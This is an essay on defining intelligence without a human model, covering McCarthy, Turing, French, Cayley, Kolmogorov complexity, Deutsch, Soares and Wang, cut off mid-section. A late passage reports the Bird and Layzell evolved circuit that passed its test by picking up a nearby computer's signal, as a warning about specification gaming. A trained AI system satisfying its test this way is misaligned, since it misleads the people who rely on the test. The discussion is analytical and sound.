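# Defining intelligence without reference to the human brain

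## What it means to define intelligence without a human model

Defining intelligence without a human model means saying what makes a system intelligent in terms that apply to any kind of system, including a program, an animal, or a machine whose senses and speed have no counterpart in people. Computer scientists and philosophers have worked on the problem since the first electronic computers. It arises because both the everyday notion of intelligence and the usual tests are based on comparing people with one another. An IQ score, for example, places a person within a human population. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that such a score would suit machines badly, since some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps shifting the average.

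In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, John McCarthy (2007) asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not relate it to human intelligence. McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had named artificial intelligence half a century earlier, answered "Not yet". He explained that researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, so they could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. He did not claim that intelligence is peculiar to people or too vague to define.

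McCarthy's own definition of intelligence, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", does not mention people. An observer can look for goal achievement in anything that acts, and McCarthy found varying kinds and degrees of intelligence in people, many animals and some machines. The word "computational" excludes success that a system owes to its body or to luck. If two robots run the same program but one has a longer arm, that robot will reach more shelves but won't be more intelligent.

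The formula leaves open which computations count, and people tend to settle this by comparison with humans. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence* (1971), McCarthy admitted that the field had no formal definition and used a human one instead, in which AI meant getting computers to solve problems for which we call people intelligent. He thought this was good enough for the short run, but his own maze example shows why it could not last. Programmers can easily write a maze-running program that beats any rat or human, but nobody would be inclined to think it especially intelligent. Similarly, a child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well at other mental tasks, but repeating digits is trivial for even a very limited computer.

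Some mechanisms, though, don't depend on the human case. McCarthy's example was alpha-beta, a rule for cutting short the search through possible moves in a game. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a gain of 5, then finds that the opponent has a reply to a second move that limits the gain to 3. The program can stop examining the second move, because the opponent's other replies might lower its value but can't raise it above 3. This reasoning rests on the structure of the game, and McCarthy concluded that good play requires the rule or something equivalent "whether the player be man, machine, or Martian". His claim is slightly too strong, since a player with unlimited time could examine every reply and choose equally well. But it holds for players with limited time, and it suggests that at least part of what intelligence requires comes from the problems rather than from the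 people who solve them.

### Thinking unlike a man

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) declined to define thinking and replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

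Turing himself raised the main objection to his imitation game. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. His reply concedes that a machine could think and still fail. In a sample exchange in his paper, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a fast and accurate machine would have to hide its speed and accuracy to win.

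The imitation game is at most a sufficient test of intelligence. McCarthy called it one-sided because a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about humans to imitate one.

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), Robert French examined how much a machine would need to know to pass the test. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly when they have just seen "bread" than when they have just seen "dog". An interrogator could measure such times in a group of people the day before, give the machine and the human the same task, and pick as the human the one whose times were closer to the group's average. To match those times, a machine would need the associations of someone who has grown up with bread and butter, which skill at solving problems would not supply. French argued that barring such questions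 as unfair would not solve the problem, because innocent-looking ones draw on the same kind of associations. For instance, a player might be asked to rate "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or purses as weapons. He accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but in his view the test guaranteed specifically "culturally-oriented human intelligence" and allowed for no degrees of intelligence, although most people would rank a spider below a sparrow and a sparrow below a dog.

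French also thought that no computer would pass the Turing test in the foreseeable future, a forecast now in dispute. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, records that some people believe large language models (programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it) have passed, that others deny it, and that some who accept the pass still deny that the models are intelligent. Settling this dispute would not determine whether a system is intelligent if it fails the test because it never had a human childhood.

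### Flying and flying like a bird

French illustrated the difficulty with a parable about flight. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers try to define flying. They reject moving through the air because a thrown pebble does that, staying aloft because clouds and balloons do, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both but cannot fly. They give up and adopt a Seagull Test: a machine can fly if they cannot tell it from a real seagull on radar screens, however long they watch. The test correctly excludes pebbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds, all of which fly.

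An engineer who took the Seagull Test as a goal would spend years on the way a gull dips in the wind. The English engineer George Cayley set a different goal in his 1809 essay *On Aerial Navigation*. He wrote that the whole problem was to make a surface support a given weight by applying power to the resistance of the air, a definition that doesn't mention birds. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, earlier builders had expected one system to produce both lift and forward motion, as in birds, so they built machines with flapping wings. Cayley relied on the shape of the wing for lift and used propulsion only for thrust. He also thought that strapping wings to a man's arms would fail, because a bird has more than two-thirds of its muscular strength in its breast, while the muscles a man could use for flapping probably make up less than a tenth of his mass.

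Cayley studied birds closely. He weighed and measured many of them and chose the rook for his calculations, because it has about one square foot of surface for each pound of weight and skims at about 34.5 feet per second. From this and other data he estimated that a curved surface, tilted six degrees to its path and moving at 34 or 35 feet per second, would meet a force of one pound per square foot. A sail of 200 square feet would then carry a man and machine weighing 200 pounds together. The backward part of the force is about 200 × tan 6°, or 21 pounds, and anything that pulls forward that hard at that speed will keep the machine up, whether it is a cord or an engine. Cayley took measurements from the rook, and from a flat plate whirled round on a five-foot arm, without trying to build a copy of either.

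Human intelligence can serve a definition in the same way, as evidence about what achieving goals involves, without becoming the standard of success. The comparison with flight is imperfect, though, because Cayley could state his goal in pounds and feet only once everybody agreed that the weight had to stay up. People have not agreed on what quantity to measure for intelligence, and the formal definitions are largely attempts to supply one.

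### How to tell and what to build

The Seagull Test is an operational definition, which specifies how to tell by observation or measurement whether a system has a property and, in better cases, to what degree. Cayley's account goes some way towards a mechanistic specification, which describes what a system must do internally in enough detail to guide its construction. The Seagull Test can show that a machine fails to fly but not why, while an inventor could use Cayley's account to work out that the sail was too small or the pull too weak.

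A system can satisfy an operational definition of intelligence without its makers understanding how it works. Turing wanted his game to admit machines whose engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate, because they reached the design largely by experiment. Genetic programming could produce such a machine. As McCarthy describes it, the technique mates random programs and selects the fittest over millions of generations. If a team selected for success at the imitation game and eventually obtained a program that deceived every interrogator, the program would fully meet the operational definition. But if the team then needed to fix a fault or make a version that ran on half the memory, they could only start the breeding again and hope. The breeding process is a recipe for finding such a program, but it consists mostly of applying the test repeatedly and doesn't specify what the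 program has to do internally.

By contrast, a programmer can implement alpha-beta from its description, but the description provides no measure of how intelligent the resulting player is.

The philosopher Ned Block points out a problem with operational definitions in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Anyone who defines intelligence as passing the Turing test stipulates that the test is infallible, so it becomes absurd to ask whether a device that passes is really intelligent, or whether one that fails did so for a reason unrelated to intelligence. Legg and Hutter make a similar case with random sequences. If a random sequence is defined as one that passes a fixed set of statistical tests, someone can construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all. Their remedy is to define the concept in its strongest form and treat every practical test as an approximation. This seems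 right, although nobody can apply such a definition exactly.

In a short note, *Defining intelligence* (1983), McCarthy was more sceptical and doubted that defining the word was useful for AI at all, a view that others dispute. He nevertheless proposed letting terms such as "understanding", "believes" and "goals" explain one another, with only the whole group tied to behaviour. Physicists, he noted, do not attempt an operational definition of the charmed quark, a subatomic particle, because what experiments can reach is not necessarily what is most elementary. They can work this way because the theory around the quark yields predictions, but McCarthy had no comparable theory of intelligence.

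### The basic concepts

Formal attempts to define intelligence without a human model draw on a few concepts from probability, economics and the theory of computation. Legg and Hutter describe a game that illustrates several of them. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

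The player is the *agent*, a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, described by how it responds to each action; here it includes the coins and whoever pays out. A *reward* is a number sent to the agent that measures how good its situation is, in this game 1 dollar or 0. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action for each history of observations and actions. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with fair coins it wins half the rounds, while always guessing zero or always guessing two wins a quarter. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%, so a better policy keeps count of the results and switches to guessing two when it detects the bias. None of these definitions restricts what the agent is made of, so they don't require a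 human model. Legg and Hutter let the actions come from an algorithm or from a human pushing buttons.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome and so ranks outcomes by preference. Unlike reward, it applies to outcomes whether or not any signal reaches the agent. Suppose the player needs two dollars for the bus home and cares about nothing else. Her utility function gives 1 to every evening that she ends with at least two dollars and 0 to every other evening. Each round offers her the same rewards as it would a player who wants as much money as possible, but the two may well play differently on the last round.

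A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to hypotheses before any observation. Suppose the player thinks the two coins are either both fair or both double-headed, and gives the second hypothesis a probability of one in ten. Both coins then land heads three rounds in a row. Fair coins do that once in 64 times and double-headed coins always do, so the probability that the coins are double-headed rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/64), or about 88%. Had she started at one in a thousand, the same three rounds would have raised it only to about 6%, so her conclusion depends on a prior that the tosses don't supply.

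Sometimes several hypotheses fit the observations equally well. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule 2k, which makes the next number 10. Legg and Hutter show that they also fit 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which makes the next number 58. Almost everyone answers 10 because the first rule is simpler. A definition that avoids the human model cannot rely on human taste to judge simplicity, so it uses the last of the concepts instead.

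The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. In symbols, for a string x,

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is the reference machine, p a program and l(p) its length in bits. Take a string of 1,000 zeros. An instruction to print 0 a thousand times produces it, and a change of one word would produce a million zeros. Now toss a fair coin 1,000 times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it, and the best one can do is a program that contains the record and prints it. Counting shows why. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length and fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

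Complexity in this sense differs from improbability. In *Randomness and Mathematical Proof*, Chaitin (1975) compares 01010101010101010101 with 01101100110111100010. A fair coin produces either with the same probability, one in 1,048,576, but the first is "01" repeated ten times and the second has no evident rule. We can't rule out a hidden one because, as Chaitin adds, nobody can prove a given number random. Finding a short program that produces a string proves that the string is simple, but failing to find one, even after a long search, doesn't prove that it is complex.

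The length of the shortest program for a string also depends on the choice of reference machine, but only up to a limit. A second universal computer can run any program written for the first if it also receives a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that translator, whatever the string. Legg and Hutter expect the addition to be small for reasonable machines. It hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but it can exceed the length of a string of twenty. Apart from this dependence on the machine, an agent's prior can favour hypotheses with short programs without relying on anyone's sense of what is simple. Legg and Hutter weight environments in this way in universal intelligence, their score for an agent's expected reward across all computable environments.

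## Whether a definition must come before the design

Cayley set out the problem of flight in 1809, and the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. The definition came first and helped the designers. Researchers disagree about whether the same holds for intelligence. Some think that nobody can build an intelligent machine without first explaining what intelligence is, while others reply that people often make things long before they can define them. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because a builder might want a definition in order to build the machine at all, to write its program by hand, to tell whether it is intelligent, or to predict what it will do.

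### Programming what nobody can explain

In an abridged essay on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), the physicist David Deutsch wrote that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, had made no progress in sixty years. He still thought AGI was possible. Under the known laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object to any desired accuracy, so some program must do whatever a brain does. But he argued that programmers can't write that program because nobody knows how brains get their results. Most importantly, nobody can explain creativity, by which he means creating new explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He considered explaining creativity a task for philosophy.

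Programmers can often do without an explanation of this kind by specifying the output they want. Deutsch argued in the full essay, which readers debated on the forum LessWrong in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, that this would fail for AGI. For a program that converts temperatures, the programmer can list correct answers in advance (100 degrees Celsius is 212 Fahrenheit) and test the program against the list. If the program must instead explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, the list would have to contain the explanation before the program ran, so the program could output nothing new. Deutsch concluded that only an algorithm with the right inner workings would succeed, which left programmers with the original problem of writing one.

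Deutsch asks for a mechanistic specification and doubts that a useful operational definition can exist. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he wrote that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning there is no fixed test of what counts as a successful output for a given input. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play, or drop a winning line for a more interesting one. Deutsch predicted that AI researchers would have to give up setting testable objectives and training programs to meet them.

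The dark matter argument does not account for specifications that describe a property of the answer without listing the answers. For example, anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without having known the factors beforehand. One of the LessWrong readers similarly argued that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter, work out their consequences and compare these with existing data, without anyone knowing the right hypothesis in advance. Another replied that trying hypotheses at random would take far too long, and took Deutsch to mean that nobody knows how to make a machine find reasonable ones quickly.

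Deutsch gives a better reply in his 2019 essay. He agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that there is no criterion of truth for explanations. Many hypotheses can fit the same data, just as two formulas fitted the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, so a program that passes the check may still have explained nothing. This reply defends his argument where people can't agree on a check, but not in mathematics, programming or games, where they can.

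Deutsch expected the missing idea to be small. He reasoned that because humans have creativity and apes lack it, the information for achieving it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that perhaps a single idea stood in the way. But a LessWrong reader pointed out that if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees already have three, the difference in DNA encodes only the fourth, and a programmer would still have to supply all four.

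### The computer the size of Jupiter

In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (2015) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a test of whether programmers understand a problem well enough to begin. He wrote that people who can't say how they would write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter are probably not ready to design a practical version. The imaginary computer has no limits on speed or memory, so any remaining difficulty must come from a gap in understanding.

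His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that supposedly played chess. Poe used his knowledge of stagecraft to work out how a person could hide inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play the game. He wrote that in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's, each step follows from the last by necessity, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, he argued, its opponent's free choices would interrupt them. Poe was right that the Turk was a hoax, but he missed that a machine's fixed procedure can contain an answer to every move the opponent might make.

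Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published such a procedure in 1950. Starting from the current position, the machine lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line ends in checkmate or a draw. Every line does end if the game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards from these endings. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. A machine that always moves to the best available position plays perfectly.

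No real computer can finish the calculation. If a typical position allows about 30 moves, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and forty such pairs give about 10¹²⁰. At a billion continuations a second, the search would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ years. Shannon therefore also described imperfect play, in which the machine searches only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by features such as the balance of pieces. Later programmers added shortcuts such as alpha-beta pruning, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That took 47 years of work after chess was understood in principle, but Soares argues that someone with only Poe's understanding could not have started it.

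Poe had an operational definition of success in chess, because the rules define checkmate, but he lacked a method. The chess story therefore suggests only that programmers need to understand a method in principle before they write a program by hand, and it doesn't show what happens when nobody has agreed on what counts as success.

Soares's second piece of evidence concerned intelligence itself. He reported that the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on AGI. The thesis sets out a theory of how to solve, in principle, any problem in which an agent learns from rewards. This formal theory seems to have encouraged the founders, although Soares added that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI, Marcus Hutter's incomputable ideal agent.

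In the comments on the post, a critic objected that the Jupiter test reflects an older style of computer science that seeks exact solutions. The critic argued that machine learning, like computer graphics, relies on approximations that people compare by experiment, and that imagining unlimited computing power can draw attention to the wrong difficulties. Soares replied with the example of the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Their makers could have said that the world was too messy for theory, he argued, but then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. The critic answered that these networks had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while trained neural networks were replacing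 them almost everywhere. Developments over the following decade supported the critic's view of how to build capable systems.

### Definitions nobody has stated

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues that researchers can't postpone defining intelligence because they already have a definition. His paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets what a project aims to build. He says that anyone who claims to be doing AI inevitably has a working definition, even if they think discussing definitions is a waste of time and theirs appears only in their choice of goal, method and evaluation standard.

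He considers it unrealistic to stop work until the field agrees on a definition, but he worries that a team with an unstated definition may have two. Some of its design decisions would then follow one idea of intelligence and some another, and if the ideas are incompatible, the project has "fatal trouble" that technical work can't fix.

Wang describes a person and a computer by what each perceives, the internal states it passes through and what it does, and he treats a definition of AI as a choice of which of these should be alike. He gives no case history, but suppose a team wants internal states like a brain's, and so gives its system a memory that fades and mixes up similar events. If the team judges the system by how accurately it recalls a million documents, the system will do badly. Better engineering of the fading memory won't help, because the memory and the test serve different aims.

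Wang counts almost any choice of goal or test as evidence of a definition, so his claim that everyone has one is hard to refute but does little to settle what must come first. His advice to state the definition is more useful. By following it, the team in the example could have seen, before they built anything, that their test did not match their design.

### Things people made before they could define them

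MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* takes a more relaxed view of precision. It quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković, who says precise definitions usually come at the end of the original research in a field. His example is number. People counted for thousands of years, but mathematicians defined number in the modern sense only after developing axiomatic set theory in the twentieth century. The article also says that mathematicians used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years without being able to say what it meant, because it shortened their work and gave correct results.

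The article's example from engineering is the self-driving car, which engineers could improve without deciding which car was the first real one. People have defined the term vaguely since the 1930s, and it isn't obvious whether it covers a car that follows a buried cable, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that could brake for obstacles but needed every turn programmed in advance. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the journey. In 2007 several cars finished an urban race while obeying the traffic laws.

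But in each of these cases, people had precise rules or measures for parts of the problem early on, while a precise definition of the whole came late or never. Mathematicians couldn't say what √−1 was, but they knew that its square is −1. They could use that rule to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 40, namely 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15, and anyone could check the result. According to a footnote in the MIRI article, the car engineers measured accident rates, speed and the share of time that a car ran without help.

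In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that people can build intelligence without a precise definition of it, just as they made fire before they understood the chemistry of combustion. They also use fire as a warning, since a forest fire burns people who don't understand it just as badly as those who do.

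The comparison with fire works well for making things but less well for recognising them. People rubbing sticks together could see and feel whether the wood had caught, even without a theory of combustion. Intelligence has no sign as obvious as heat. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest treating "intelligence" as a label for an observed phenomenon. They apply it to capabilities such as predicting and steering the world, whatever internal processes produce them, which is already a loose operational definition.

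In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that in the history of AI, general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. In chess, for example, Deep Blue won by searching on a massive scale, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than build in what people have already discovered.

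Sutton's essay counts against Deutsch's demand for an explanation more than against the need for a stated goal. A search needs a target, and a learning program needs a measure of improvement. Deep Blue's designers had to specify checkmate as the goal, even though they could leave out much of what grandmasters know.

### What training produced

The makers of large language models followed a recipe close to Sutton's. They begin with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. They show it a stretch of text, and the program gives a probability to each word that might come next. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) A formula scores the prediction against the actual next word:

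loss = −log₂ p(actual next word).

The loss is 2 bits if the program gave the actual word a probability of one in four, and 1 bit if it gave one in two. A training procedure then nudges all the adjustable numbers in the direction that would have slightly reduced the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. People can carry out all of these steps without agreeing on what intelligence is.

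The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an explanation must come first. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had earned a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, so nobody could have specified the proofs beforehand. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say that the field's recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs, after attempts to understand intelligence had stagnated for years.

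Deutsch can answer that such systems are not what he meant by AGI. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk listed by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The olympiad fits this reply fairly well, because a committee chose the problems and a proof has a definite standard of correctness. His view of language models seems not to have become more favourable since the talk. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* (2026) includes a discussion with him on 30 July 2026 about the limitations of the approach.

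However, Deutsch agreed that it would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed this case in an exchange that The Decoder reports in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Deutsch still maintained that nobody can test for AGI as one tests software, because thinking consists mainly of choosing one's motivations, and we recognise that in people by telling their story.

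Deutsch's concession matters for the 2012 argument. If OpenAI produced GPT-8 by training, and its developers understood it no better than they understand current models, he would have to accept that people had made an AGI without first explaining creativity. That has not happened, but he has accepted that an observation could settle the question.

### Whether a training objective is a definition

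Someone who thinks a definition must come before the design might reply that the developers had one, the loss formula. This is partly right, because the formula scores any system that assigns probabilities to text, whatever the system is made of. It is therefore an exact operational definition of skill at predicting text.

Skill at predicting text can differ from intelligence, however. The player in Turing's sample exchange got a sum wrong, as people often do. A program that predicts such exchanges well must allow for these errors, so the formula would penalise it for being certain of the right answer. The formula also measures programs against a human standard, because people wrote most of the text. Developers could do without a definition of intelligence that makes no reference to humans partly because they used human intelligence as their example, in the form of trillions of written words.

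Developers also train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, for example by running a program the model has written. This standard does not depend on resemblance to people, since a program that sorts a list correctly earns the reward even if no human would have thought of its method. A large collection of such tasks begins to resemble Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring reward across many environments. But developers choose the tasks because they are useful or easy to check, and they have no principle for deciding which tasks belong in the collection or how much each should count.

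In Wang's view, a laboratory's working definition of intelligence can be inferred from the objective, tasks and tests it uses to judge its models. If so, the success of training shows that such a definition doesn't need to contain much. The developers needed a score that they could calculate automatically and that tended to rise as the system became more capable, but the score did not have to capture what intelligence is.

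### What a builder needs a definition for

People can build an intelligent system without defining intelligence if they can find a process that produces such a system. Evolution is the clearest evidence that such processes exist, because this evidence holds whether or not language models count as intelligent. Evolution produced human beings before anyone existed to define intelligence. Deutsch argued in the full 2012 essay that programmers couldn't imitate evolution, because only judges who can already think could decide which programs pass the Turing test. But evolution needed no such judges, because our ancestors only had to survive and reproduce, and intelligence helped them do so. In 2019 Deutsch considered evolving an AGI from simpler programs in a virtual environment, and objected that success would involve vast suffering.

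A programmer who writes a program by hand, rather than training it, has to know what each step is for, and nothing in the history of training contradicts Deutsch or Soares about this. Deep Blue's programmers wrote it by hand, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that anyone can inspect a piece of its code and see what it does and how it fits with the rest. Nobody has written a comparable program for intelligence in general. That those who tried have failed is some evidence that they lacked the necessary explanation, though it is also possible that no short explanation exists.

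Knowing whether one has succeeded also requires at least a rough operational definition. Deutsch believes, as he thinks Turing did, that we will know an AGI when we see one. This is doubtful, because people have spent years looking at the same language models and still disagree about whether they are intelligent. For some purposes the disagreement doesn't matter. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a machine that did first-rate science thousands of times faster than people would have enormous effects whatever anyone called it. But a laboratory that says it has built an AGI, or a government that wants to regulate AGIs, needs to say what it counts as one.

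The remaining reason to want a definition is to predict what a system will do and decide whether to trust it, which was Soares's main concern in 2015. He acknowledged that researchers were making useful systems by trial and error without knowing why they worked so well. He counted language and vision among the problems that programmers could already solve in principle, given an indestructible box that presents questions and scores the answers. A program with unlimited computing power could test every hypothesis about the box and give the answers that would score highest under the hypotheses that survived. Trained language models are therefore not counterexamples to his test. The problems he thought nobody could solve on any computer included making a machine reliably pursue a goal in the outside world.

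One thing Soares expected hasn't happened so far. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its picture of the world, and strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain it. He thought it less likely that the programmer would say they didn't know either, and had just trained a big neural network for a long time. Developers of today's most capable systems would have to give an answer much closer to the second one.

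To show why this is dangerous, Soares described a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One design did not use capacitors, which are essential in oscillators that people design. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed the test the program was given, but it would not have worked in a room without a computer.

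A better operational definition, such as one requiring the circuit to oscillate in several different rooms, could have exposed the fault, but only if the experimenters had suspected that the surroundings mattered. Testing on a simulated board would not have helped if the people who wrote the simulation hadn't thought to include radio waves. An engineer who understood how the circuit worked would have seen the problem without having to move the circuit. This is why Soares called extensive testing essential but not sufficient, and why even an exact definition of intelligence would not give him the account of the mechanism that he needed.

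For trained models, such an account may not exist in a form people could use. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be no complete and short description of how a model like ChatGPT works, since the causes of a single behaviour may be spread over a thousand places. They still think that intelligence in general is intelligible, and they explain the difference by comparing it to fire. Nobody may ever be able to predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to drift west, but chemists found out what fire is. As evidence that intelligence has a common principle, they note that much the same brains made the first hand axes and later designed nuclear reactors, a task evolution can't have prepared them for. That is a reason to look for the principle, but it may not be simple enough to build from.

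## What a usable definition has to satisfy

Wang takes his standards for a good definition of intelligence from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who needed similar standards for defining "probability" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap called the task explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for use in science. Because the everyday concept is vague, he thought one could ask whether the replacement was satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals, but that it made little sense to ask whether it was correct. He judged this by four requirements: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

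### Four requirements and definitions that fail them

Similarity means that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, an example from Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), fails this requirement. Anyone with a stopwatch could measure it, but it would have nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Wang requires a definition of intelligence to cover an ordinary human being and exclude conventional programs for sorting or arithmetic, which most people don't consider intelligent. It also can't depend on biological or social features peculiar to humans, because people already talk meaningfully about animal and extraterrestrial intelligence.

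The Cambridge Dictionary's definition is not exact enough. It defines intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well" and to reach reasoned opinions. But "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence", and Chen adds that "learn well" may mean different things for a person and a machine. "Memory" has the same problem. We can add memory to a computer but not to a person, so a definition based on making good use of memory would measure two different things. Writing the definition as a formula only partly solves this. Wang notes that people still argue about how to apply probability, even though its axioms completely fix its mathematical meaning.

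Carnap called a concept fruitful if it appears in many general laws, as temperature does. Wang also wants a definition to guide design by separating the features of human intelligence that a machine must reproduce from those it can omit. Chen looks for a test that researchers have the resources to run and whose results carry over to the real world. Defining intelligence as the total electrical activity of the brain over some period fails because that activity is hard to measure with current technology. The definition would also be no help in designing a machine without neurons. Carnap had seen exact measures fail too, when some psychologists defined quantities by precise tests, found no laws connecting the results with anything else, and dropped them.

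Carnap ranked simplicity last and used it mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good. On Chen's analysis, an IQ score is not as simple as it seems, because it combines several subtests with different weights, adjusts the result to other people's scores, and assumes that the peculiarities of the subtests cancel out.

These requirements often conflict. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gave up ordinary usage for a concept more useful in biology. The psychologist Edwin Boring made a similar trade when he defined measurable intelligence as what the tests of intelligence test. He admitted that this definition was narrow, and it excludes infants and cats, who can't take the tests. Staying closer to ordinary usage can also make a definition harder to apply. Defining intelligence as adaptation to an environment seems to include bacteria. Requiring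 the adaptation to come from the system's own beliefs and desires would exclude them, but then someone would have to determine whether a given machine has beliefs.

Wang selects a definition by a weighted sum of the four scores and accepts that researchers will choose different weights. Chen first rejects any definition that does very badly on even one requirement. Chen's procedure seems better, because a weighted sum could favour the 100-metre definition if exactness and simplicity had enough weight.

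A list without the similarity requirement can admit very different definitions. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) asks for a definition that is operational, falsifiable and equally applicable to humans, machines and natural systems. Ng defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate more examples of it. Ng accepts that, on this definition, a system that has merely memorised its answers can be intelligent and a species expresses intelligence by producing offspring. A critic could object that hardly anyone uses the word this way, but Ng's list doesn't require a definition to match common usage.

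### Five ways to abstract from the human mind

Most definitions of AI begin with people and then leave something out. To show what each leaves out, Wang writes an agent as ⟨P, S, A⟩, the sequences of its percepts (what it takes in), internal states and actions over a period of time. Each definition then specifies in what sense a computer C is similar to a human H, or C ≈ H. Suppose, for example, that a person and a machine each have to find their way around an unfamiliar city.

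*Structure-AI* requires all three sequences to match:

Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Sᶜ ≈ Sᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ.

Under this definition, a machine travelling the same streets as a person must go through similar internal states and make similar turns. A designer can compare a model with a real brain, but the definition doesn't specify which features of the brain matter, so the designer has to copy them all. Ordinary artificial neural networks don't belong to this type, because their makers borrow ideas from the brain but don't aim to reproduce it. Wang adds that even an accurate copy of a brain might not behave like a person, since human behaviour also depends on a human body and human experience.

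*Behaviour-AI* drops the internal states:

Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ.

If intelligence is defined as behaving like a person, a machine can use any mechanism, provided it does what a person would do, including making the same mistakes. Turing's imitation game is the best-known example. The designer has plenty of data on human behaviour to compare the machine with, but no guidance on which mechanism to choose. The definition still depends on human culture and biology, because they affect what people do.

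*Capability-AI* compares only particular problems and their solutions. For some moments i and j,

pᵢᶜ ≈ pⱼᴴ, aᵢᶜ ≈ aⱼᴴ.

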